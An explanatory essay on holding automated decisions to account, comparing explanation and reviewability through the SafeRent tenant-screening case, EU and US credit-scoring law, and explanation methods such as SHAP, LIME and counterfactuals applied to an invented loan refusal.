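# Reviewability and explanation as standards of accountability for automated decisions

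## What does it take to hold an automated decision to account?

Automated decision-making covers decisions about people or organisations made by software, or by humans relying on its output. Banks use it to grant credit, public bodies to award benefits and housing, and employers to sift job applications. Somebody has to answer for these decisions when they go wrong, and lawyers and computer scientists have proposed two main ways to arrange that. The first is explanation, in which the decision-maker tells people how it reached a decision or what most affected it. The second is reviewability, in which the decision-maker keeps records of the whole process, from commissioning the system to the effects of its decisions, so that courts, regulators and others can examine it.

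*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), which set out reviewability as a general framework, defines automated decisions broadly. It counts a decision as automated even if a human makes it and software supplies only part of the information. Data protection law is narrower. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reserves its stricter rules for decisions that are *solely* automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses the term in much the same narrow sense in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The narrower definition is a problem because the human involved may contribute very little. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the regulator engaged with more than 30 employers for a March 2026 report on recruitment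 tools and found that employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight.

### One refusal, several firms

In May 2021, Mary Louis tried to rent an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that paid about 69% of the rent. Metropolitan Management Group, which managed the building, rejected her application because of a score from SafeRent Solutions, a firm that screens tenants for landlords. Louis and another renter sued both companies.

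In their amended complaint, published by the National Consumer Law Center (2022), the plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent computed a score between 200 and 800 from credit-bureau data, bankruptcy records, overdue accounts and eviction history, and kept the weights secret from renters and landlords. They alleged that landlords chose the minimum score with SafeRent's guidance, without knowing how the scores were calculated, and that leasing staff received the score with an "approve" or "deny". According to the complaint, an employee at one property wrote that staff did not know why applicants failed, "other than their score was not high enough".

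Mary Louis scored 324, and the 11-page screening report did not explain how SafeRent had calculated that figure, according to the Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024). Louis appealed with references from two landlords showing 16 years of rent paid early or on time, but the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. SafeRent argued in court that it did not make the final decision (Fortune, 2024), so by the two companies' accounts, neither was responsible for refusing her.

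In July 2023 the court ruled that the Fair Housing Act, the US law against discrimination in housing, applied to SafeRent, so the main claims could go ahead. The case then settled for up to $2.275 million, with final approval in November 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. No court decided whether the score discriminated. But for at least five years, the settlement bars SafeRent from using its scoring model to give landlords "approve" or "decline" recommendations on voucher holders unless civil rights experts have validated the model.

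Even in this ordinary case, the model was one part among several. Credit bureaus supplied the data, a vendor built the score, a landlord bought it and set the pass mark, and staff passed on the result. Cobbe and colleagues call this a socio-technical process, meaning one made up of technology and the people and organisations that commission, build and use it. A fault can enter at any point, and the person it harms may have to trace it beyond the landlord. The Markup, a news outlet that investigated errors in tenant screening reports, found that a rejected renter must ask the screening company to correct an error. The company has 30 days to respond, by which time the apartment may have gone to someone else.

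### Actors and forums

People often use "accountability" as little more than a term of praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and offered a narrower definition, which most writing on algorithms has since adopted. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

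Under this definition, publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it. An account given only when the actor chooses does not count either, since the actor must be obliged, formally or informally, to give it. Nor does a reply that the forum cannot question. Metropolitan was therefore not accountable to Louis when it rejected the appeal, because Louis could not question the decision or bring about any consequences. The lawsuit made both possible. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include forums such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but can still secure redress.

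Bovens distinguished at least five kinds of forum:

- political: elected representatives, parties, voters and the media
- legal: the courts
- administrative: auditors, inspectors, regulators and ombudsmen
- professional: peers and disciplinary bodies
- social: interest groups, clients and the public at large

A refused applicant is a social forum, and Bovens had doubts about social forums because they often lack any power to judge or to impose consequences. An applicant who wants more than a reply usually has to go to a court or a regulator.

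Two difficulties follow. The first is what Bovens called the problem of many eyes: an organisation answers to several forums that apply different criteria and want different information. The second is the problem of many hands: a forum often cannot tell which of many people contributed what. One of Bovens's remedies for many hands is to treat the whole organisation as a single actor and let it assign blame internally. That works inside one public agency, the setting Bovens had in mind. It works less well for SafeRent and Metropolitan, where the contributors belonged to different companies and the dispute was partly about which company was the actor.

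The model has nonetheless remained in use. Cobbe and colleagues apply it to both private and public decisions, and *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, still starts from it. *LAAF* also lists the standards for judging the actor as a separate element, which is useful because a forum needs standards to assess an account.

### A loan refused

An invented lender gives a simpler case than SafeRent. It scores applicants with a formula:

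score = 50 + 0.5 × income in thousands of euros − 10 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant earns €40,000, and the file shows two missed payments. The applicant starts with 50 points, gains 20 for income and loses 20 for the missed payments. The final score is 50, so the lender refuses the loan.

The applicant missed one payment, but the file counts it twice. With the correct count, the score would be 60, enough for approval. The lender had also recently raised its pass mark from 50 to 60. Under the old mark, the applicant would have got the loan even with the duplicate on file. The duplicate is a factual error, but it is less clear whether the new pass mark is wrong, because the lender did not test the change and 60 may be a sensible figure.

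Suppose the applicant wants to contest the decision by arguing that it was wrong and that the lender should reverse it. The most useful evidence would be the list of recorded missed payments, with dates and the name of whoever supplied each record. Two entries with the same date and amount would probably settle the matter, yet the list hardly explains the score. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) covers such cases by defining what a challenger needs as "information", which is broader than explanation. Its example is information about how uncertain the model was in the particular case, which doesn't explain the result but can help to show that someone should overturn it.

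A regulator would be less interested in one person's payment history than in how many applicants have scored between 50 and 59 since the pass mark changed, whether people in that band used to repay their loans, how common duplicates are in the supplier's data, and whether the lender refuses some groups more often than others. A court hearing the applicant's claim is concerned with the single case. It needs to establish who decided to raise the pass mark, what they knew at the time, and whether the lender or the data supplier is liable for the false entry.

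*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses its own credit-scoring example to write separate explanations for the applicant, the auditor and the developer. The applicant gets a plain sentence about income and a missed card payment, and the developer gets the contribution of each input and a note on where the model makes mistakes. The paper concedes that the plain sentence may not persuade applicants, because they may not know who set the threshold or why.

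### What people mean by "explanation"

People use "explanation" to mean an account of how an output arose, the reasons that make a decision acceptable, or a history of how the whole process came to be as it is. A lender could supply any one of these without the others.

How the output arose is a matter of fact. For the loan, it is the sum above, in which income added 20 points, missed payments took away 20, and the total fell 10 short. Tajouri and colleagues reserve the word "explanation" for this sort of account, which is meant to help the recipient understand what happened.

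A justification gives reasons why a decision was acceptable under some rule or standard. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan because the applicant's debts exceed 45% of income, and defends the limit by citing a regulation meant to stop people from borrowing too much. The applicant can argue that the lender has misread the regulation, or that a new job changes their circumstances. Nobody can dispute a calculation such as 50 + 20 − 20 in the same way. Kolarova and Schmude therefore argue that contesting a decision requires transparency about the rationale as well as about the system. The two sides may still disagree about what counts as a rationale, as *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warns. The lender may consider "our policy requires 60" a complete answer, while the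 applicant wants to know why it requires 60.

Offering a justification for a decision does not make the decision right. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) points out that the EU's Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

The account of the whole process goes back further than either. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) proposes that explanations include an organisation's reasons for developing and deploying a system. For the lender, that would mean saying why it uses this formula, where it gets its payment data, and how the pass mark came to change. Reviewability is meant to preserve much of this information, so it is clearer to keep "explanation" for accounts of how a decision was reached.

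### Why the answers can be hard to get

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016). Cobbe and colleagues use the names that the philosopher John Danaher gave them on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016). Intentional opacity is secrecy, usually commercial, as with SafeRent's undisclosed weights. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system calculated rental subsidies because the system was an outside supplier's intellectual property. Illiterate opacity comes from a lack of expertise, when the information is available but only a specialist can understand it. Intrinsic opacity arises because a machine-learning model may combine its inputs in a way that matches no human line of reasoning, so that even specialists struggle to follow it.

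The invented lender's formula has no intrinsic opacity, because anyone who can multiply can check it. Yet the applicant cannot see that one payment appears twice, and the lender may be unable to explain why the pass mark went up if nobody there wrote down the reason. Cobbe and colleagues call it unwitting opacity when the people who design, buy and run a system do not think to record the organisational side of it. They also list two forms in which an organisation buries the relevant facts in a mass of material, either on purpose (strategic opacity) or because it never considered who would be reading (inadvertent opacity).

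A court can order a company to reveal a trade secret, an expert can interpret a technical file, and a lender can replace a complex model with a simpler one or use a method that approximates its behaviour. These remedies don't help if nobody made the relevant record.

### The two standards

Explanation, as a standard of accountability, requires the decision-maker to say how it reached a decision or what most affected the result. The explanation usually goes to the decision subject, the person the decision is about, but auditors and developers may receive one too. It can cover a single decision or the model's general behaviour. If the model is simple enough to read, the explanation can come directly from it; if not, a post-hoc method can compute one afterwards. European law contains versions of this standard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes a passage of the AI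 Act that provides for "clear and meaningful explanations" to people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems. The invented lender would meet a basic form of the standard by telling the applicant how many points income and missed payments each contributed, and what the pass mark was.

Reviewability requires the organisations involved to keep technical and organisational records, from the commissioning of the system to any later investigation. These records must allow others to assess the process as a whole and in individual cases. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides them into records from a system, such as logs of what it did, and records about it, such as risk assessments, test criteria and staff manuals. The standard is modelled on English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether a public body followed a proper process, and seldom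 whether it reached the best outcome. The records are for whoever has to examine the decision, who may not be the applicant. The invented lender would have to keep the two payment entries and their source, the old and new pass marks, the name of whoever approved the change, and the results of any tests, or a note that no tests were done.

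## What explanation does the law require, and why?

A person who gets an explanation may want to understand the decision, to challenge it, or to get a different result next time. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell set out these three aims in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), and each calls for different information. The applicant refused by the invented lender can understand the result if told that the score was 50 and the pass mark 60. When applying again next year, the applicant would be helped more by knowing that an income of €60,000 would have been enough. To challenge the refusal, the applicant needs to see that the file lists the same missed payment twice. A lender could explain the result and what would have changed it without revealing that error.

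A challenger also needs a rule that the decision may have broken. German data protection law, for example, lists the circumstances in which a credit agency may count an unpaid debt. One is that the debtor was sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and has not disputed the claim. Someone who received a single reminder may have a good case, but can make it only if they know which debts the agency counted.

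### Informed self-advocacy

These aims show why an explanation is useful. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people also have a moral right to one. The argument concerns institutions, such as employers and welfare agencies, that people cannot easily leave and that make decisions about them under rules others wrote. People in this position have an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to the decision-makers and to further them within the institution. They need to know the rules so that they can plan around them before a decision and, afterwards, point out a mistake or object that a rule is unfair. Vredenburgh holds that this interest is important enough that institutions owe people the explanations it depends on.

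On this view the right has little to do with software, since an official who applies secret rules by hand wrongs people in the same way. The right covers the reasons for the rules as well as the rules that produced the result, because people who don't know why an institution has its rules can complain only that it misapplied them. The invented lender's points breakdown would explain the result but not justify the rules. To do that, the lender would have to say why it moved the pass mark to 60.

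The argument is strongest for decisions about benefits, housing and work, where people have few alternatives. It is weaker when a customer refused by one shop can go to another, unless every shop buys its scores from the same agency.

### The burden on individuals

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would do much good. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that information gives people control. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. Edwards and Veale compared explanation rights to privacy notices, which formally give people control but in practice leave them to click "accept".

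Edwards and Veale also argued that individual rights are poorly suited to addressing harms to groups. Suppose the invented lender's new pass mark mostly excludes people with irregular work. Each person receives an accurate account of their own income and missed payments, but none can see the pattern from their own case. Edwards and Veale put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments, certification and duties to build data protection into a system's design.

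One reply to the point about burden is that a right can help people who never use it, because a single determined claimant, backed by a lawyer or a charity, can obtain a ruling that binds a whole industry. This happened in an EU case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. But the case also shows how heavy the burden can be. The claimant won in an Austrian court in October 2019, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice was still settling what the credit agency had to tell her.

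The law professor Margot Kaminski argued in *Binary Governance* (2019) that individual rights and oversight of whole systems depend on each other. An auditor may find that a lender treats irregular workers badly without noticing that one applicant's file contains a duplicate. Regulators also learn where to look partly from individual complaints. This is a good argument for having both, but explanation is still a poor remedy for group harm, because correct individual explanations will not reveal a pattern unless somebody collects and compares them.

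### Did the GDPR contain the right at all?

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether Articles 13 to 15 and 22 of the EU's GDPR had created a right to explanation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

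For automated decisions under Article 22, Articles 13 to 15 require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for access.

None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. Only Recital 71 does, listing "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a regulation but do not bind anyone by themselves.

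Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the argument with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017), which had circulated since 2016. They wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They thought an explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, for example whether belonging to a minority makes the model less likely to recommend a loan.

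Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of why it produced a particular result, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Articles 13 and 14 usually apply before any decision exists, so they can only require information about the system in general. They read Article 15, which uses the same words, in the same way. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital. They concluded that people had only a limited "right to be informed".

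In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and for some purpose, most obviously to let that person use their other rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted that explaining the system could be kept separate from explaining a single result. With the invented lender, anyone who knows the formula and the applicant's data can work out the score, so a complete account of the system already explains the individual result.

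The narrow reading would let the lender publish one web page for everybody saying that it considers income and payment history, while the wider reading would require it to give this applicant information about this particular refusal. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court both leaned towards general information, such as the overall weight of each factor across all cases.

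### SCHUFA and the firm that only supplies the score

The Court of Justice decided who owed an explanation before it settled what one had to contain. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. SafeRent later made a similar argument in the Louis case.

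In December 2023, the CJEU (2023) ruled that producing a score is itself automated decision-making under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 has three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA calculated that probability automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the applicant's score was insufficient.

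The Court was worried about a gap in protection when two firms divide a decision between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank might owe an explanation, but it generally would not have the information needed to give one.

Whether the ruling applies depends on how the lender uses the score, so a bank that treats the score as one consideration among many may fall outside it. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore lawful only if it fitted one of the exceptions, and the Court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid one.

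### A €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing anything further.

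The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the Federal Administrative Court found that nobody could understand from this how the agency had calculated the score. The decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused. The city thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent CK nothing new since the judgment.

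CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to establish what the agency should hand over. The expert listed:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor
- the formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation against other results. She had good reason to check it, because the information the agency had sent her suggested very good credit standing, yet the agency had actually assessed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

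### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

To interpret "meaningful information about the logic involved", the Court of Justice first compared the language versions of the GDPR. Some stress whether the information is useful or relevant, while others stress its importance, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also read "logic" broadly, since the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". From the wording alone, it concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information about how an organisation automatically uses personal data to reach a particular result.

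The Court then considered the purpose of the right. Article 22 lets people give their point of view and contest an automated decision, and they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. Reading Article 15 together with Recital 71, the Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result. Although the recital was still not binding, the Court used it to interpret the binding text of Article 15. This reading largely settled the old dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles.

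The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and must let the person understand which of their data the controller used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, adds that the person should understand how the controller used that data.

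A controller cannot meet this duty by sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report cites research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that fits the Court's view. Participants who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average.

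The Court objected to giving a formula in place of an explanation, but it did not say that formulas must stay secret. The invented lender's formula is one line long, and an applicant might well find it the clearest explanation available.

The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term. The invented lender could say that the applicant would have passed with one missed payment on file instead of two, which would probably lead the applicant to notice the duplicate. It could also truthfully say that an income of €60,000 would have been enough, but the applicant would then learn nothing about the error. Since the Court gave this kind of explanation only as one possibility and left the choice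 to national judges, a lender that always picks the second kind of statement cannot be sure of meeting its duty.

"Actually applied" may prove the most demanding phrase in the judgment. CK had received a description that did not match the result used against her. The CJEU held that if the two really differed, the agency had to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result, so a plausible account of how such scores generally work would not be enough.

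It is less clear how CK could tell whether a new explanation was true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to verify it. The Court of Justice referred to the separate right of access, which lets people check whether their personal data are correct, and did not endorse the expert's list. A person can therefore find a wrong date of birth in the file more easily than a false description of how the agency used that date.

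### Who sees a trade secret?

Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the competent regulator or court. That body weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. It can allow partial disclosure but should not withhold everything.

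A regulator is in some ways better placed than an applicant to receive such material. It can demand whatever it needs for its work, and its staff are bound by professional secrecy. It could also compare CK's score with other customers' scores without showing her their data. But a regulator can review the decision this way only if the agency can still produce the data, the formula and the score as they stood when the operator refused her. A right to explanation therefore depends on the records that reviewability requires.

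Data Protection Report points out that it is unclear which authority is competent when a business operates worldwide, what assurances a company gets before it hands over a secret, and how it could appeal against disclosure. It adds that the regulator or court may lack the expertise to understand what it receives. If a model's own developers cannot fully follow it, the kind of explanation the Court suggested may take a lot of work and still be approximate. The privacy group noyb has tested the limits of the right with a complaint in Sweden about how Swedbank calculates mortgage rates.

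### Two newer rights in EU law

EU laws other than the GDPR now also create rights to explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act does so for certain high-risk AI systems, and Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive does so for assessments of whether a borrower can repay. The directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws implementing it.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
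|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which another firm draws strongly | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
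| Who must explain | The controller, which may be the firm that computes the score | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | The creditor |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision |

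The triggers matter most when a human takes part in the decision. Suppose an employee of the invented lender considers every score alongside other documents and sometimes overrules it. The decision is then probably not solely automated, so the applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The directive still applies because the decision involved automated processing, and Article 86 does not require a solely automated decision either. Both newer rights therefore make it harder to avoid explaining a decision by adding an employee to the process.

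They also put the duty on the organisation that deals with the applicant. Applicants therefore do not have to find the firm that produced the score, but the lender may not know how its supplier calculated it, which is the difficulty the Court saw in SCHUFA. A lender that buys scores will need a contract that lets it obtain enough information to answer applicants.

Article 86 also covers more than the model, because to describe a system's role in the procedure, an organisation has to say whether the score determined the decision, who could depart from it, and what else they considered. Had such a right applied to Mary Louis's case, Metropolitan would have had to say that its staff received a recommendation to deny her application and, by its own account, could not override it. That fact would have been more useful to Louis than the weight SafeRent gave to a late payment. The wording does not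 clearly cover earlier choices, such as why the landlord bought the system or how it set the pass mark.

Credit decisions may fall outside Article 86. The article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that the directive replaces it for credit scoring. But "to the extent" could also mean that Article 86 still supplies whatever the directive lacks, perhaps including a fuller account of the system's role. According to Data Protection Report, the first case to reach the Court of Justice under the AI Act concerned a similar right to an explanation.

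The start date of Article 86 is also open to dispute. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in a different chapter, which contains the main duties and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Article 86 relies on that classification, so if the classification rules start later, an organisation can argue that the right does not cover any system until then.

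### How much is an explanation of "logic"?

The directive does not define "logic", "significance" or "effects", and Górski points out that these words could cover anything from a notice that the lender used AI to the full set of formulas. Górski argues that consumers need a justification that states the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and gives an argument connecting them. A bank that relies on a credit agency should not be able to simply announce that the agency has decided, just as a judge cannot do so when relying on an expert.

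The law offers some support for this. Under European guidelines on automated decisions, controllers should explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. The directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate financial information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan, so a lender that complies should be able to say why it needs each piece of information. In CK's case, the Court of Justice also referred to understanding the reasons that led to a decision.

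Even so, Górski's reading goes further than anything the Court has held. The phrase "the procedure and principles actually applied" could cover the invented lender's pass mark of 60 without requiring the lender to justify it. Vredenburgh's argument gives a moral reason to prefer the broader reading, but a national court may decide that lawmakers required less.

### The proposal to change Article 22

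The Commission has also proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. Its "digital omnibus" of November 2025, a package of amendments to EU data law, would turn the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would give lenders a firmer basis for automation. The proposal would matter less for explanation, because Articles 13 to 15 contain the duty to provide meaningful information.

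Member states have shown little interest in this part of the package. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note, lists the simplification measures then in the text, which do not include a rewritten Article 22.

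Some changes on that list could affect people seeking an explanation. One would add criteria for deciding when a person's request to a controller is excessive. Some member states wanted to let controllers refuse a request if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" it was excessive or abusive, but the Council presidency objected that this would affect people's rights and did not match recent case law. Another change would relax the duty to inform people if they probably have the information already and the processing is unlikely to create a high risk.

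None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that in February. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of it remain in force.

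### Specific reasons in American credit law

The US requirement that lenders give reasons is much older than the EU's requirement, but it covers a narrower set of decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either state the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them.

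Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and the official commentary adds that for a scoring system these must be factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not say merely that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, or that the refusal followed from its internal policies. Staff at one SafeRent client could tell applicants only that "their score was not high enough", which would not satisfy this rule.

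The duty is still fairly limited. The commentary does not require lenders to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so the invented lender could list only "income" and "missed payments". The applicant would not learn how many missed payments were on file or what the pass mark was. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives applicants some further information. When a lender, landlord or employer turns someone down because of a report from a consumer reporting agency, it must name the agency and tell the person of their right to a free copy and to dispute errors. The copy may be more useful than the reasons to an applicant with a duplicate on file, because it could show the error.

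The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders could not use a model if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders could not pick the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if the real reason was something else, such as a detail of the applicant's spending.

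The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal left the Act and Regulation B in place, so lenders must still give specific reasons whatever model they use. But it removed the Bureau's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse, only a few months after the Court of Justice adopted the same principle for the EU.

### Colorado's replacement law

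No general federal law extends these duties to every area where organisations use automated decisions, but Colorado has tried to do so at state level. Its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have required risk programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes as a lighter, disclosure-based approach without those requirements.

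The new law covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law applies when technology that processes personal data materially influences a decision in one of these areas, even if a human makes the final decision. The organisation must notify people when they interact with such a system. If the outcome is adverse, the organisation has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. People can also ask for their data, have factual errors corrected, and request a meaningful human review.

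The right to an account of the system's role resembles Article 86, and the right to correction would help the applicant with the duplicate. How much the description must contain depends on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, when the duties begin. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the start.

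Colorado has gone in the opposite direction from Edwards and Veale's recommendation, keeping the individual rights and dropping the assessments that might have uncovered harm to groups. Developers must still give their customers technical documentation that includes the system's known limitations, and both developers and customers must keep the records needed to prove compliance for at least three years. But the act gives individuals no new right to sue over a breach. Enforcement is up to the attorney general, who until 2030 must first give an organisation 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

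## Can explanation methods show that a decision was wrong?

None of these laws prescribes a method for producing explanations. The invented lender hardly needs one, since anyone can read its formula. A lender whose model combines hundreds of decision trees will usually use a post-hoc method, which runs altered versions of the applicant's data through the model and summarises how the output changes. Most findings from several 2026 papers on these methods count against the claim, often made by researchers, that they help people contest decisions.

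### Four methods, one refused loan

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. For a refused loan applicant, this could be an income of €60,000 instead of €40,000, or one missed payment instead of two. These methods usually look for the smallest change, but whether €20,000 more income is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment depends on how the lender chooses to measure size.

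SHAP is a feature attribution method. It takes the gap between the applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The share of input j is

Φⱼ(x) = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}, x) − v(J, x) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set J of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(J, x) is the average score when the inputs in J keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among applicants generally. In effect, SHAP fixes the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes.

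Suppose the lender's applicants earn €50,000 on average and have 0.5 missed payments. The formula then needs four values:

- neither input fixed: 50 + 25 − 5 = 70
- only income fixed: 50 + 20 − 5 = 65
- only missed payments fixed: 50 + 25 − 20 = 55
- both fixed: 50 + 20 − 20 = 50

Setting income to this applicant's value lowers the score by 5 whether it comes first (70 to 65) or second (55 to 50), so income gets −5. Missed payments get −15 by the same reasoning. Together they account for the 20-point difference between the average applicant's score and this applicant's.

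LIME generates many made-up applicants who resemble the real one, runs the model on each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Since the lender's formula is already a straight line, LIME would recover its weights of 0.5 points for each extra €1,000 and −10 for each missed payment. With a more complicated model, the line approximates the model only for applicants similar to the real one, and the user of the method chooses how similar they must be.

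An anchor is a rule that is enough to determine the decision, at least in most cases. "Income below €60,000 and at least two missed payments" is an anchor for this refusal, because the lender refuses everyone who meets both conditions. An anchor's precision is the share of matching cases that get the same decision, which is 100% here.

### The duplicate and the pass mark

All four explanations are correct and give the applicant some help. SHAP attributes three times as many lost points to missed payments as to income, so the applicant has a reason to check the missed payments first. Someone who remembers missing only one payment might then ask where the second came from.

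But the explanations do not show that the second entry is a copy of the first. The formula uses the number 2 in the same way whether it is right or wrong. An applicant who has forgotten the details, or who did miss payments to several companies, could easily accept the figure.

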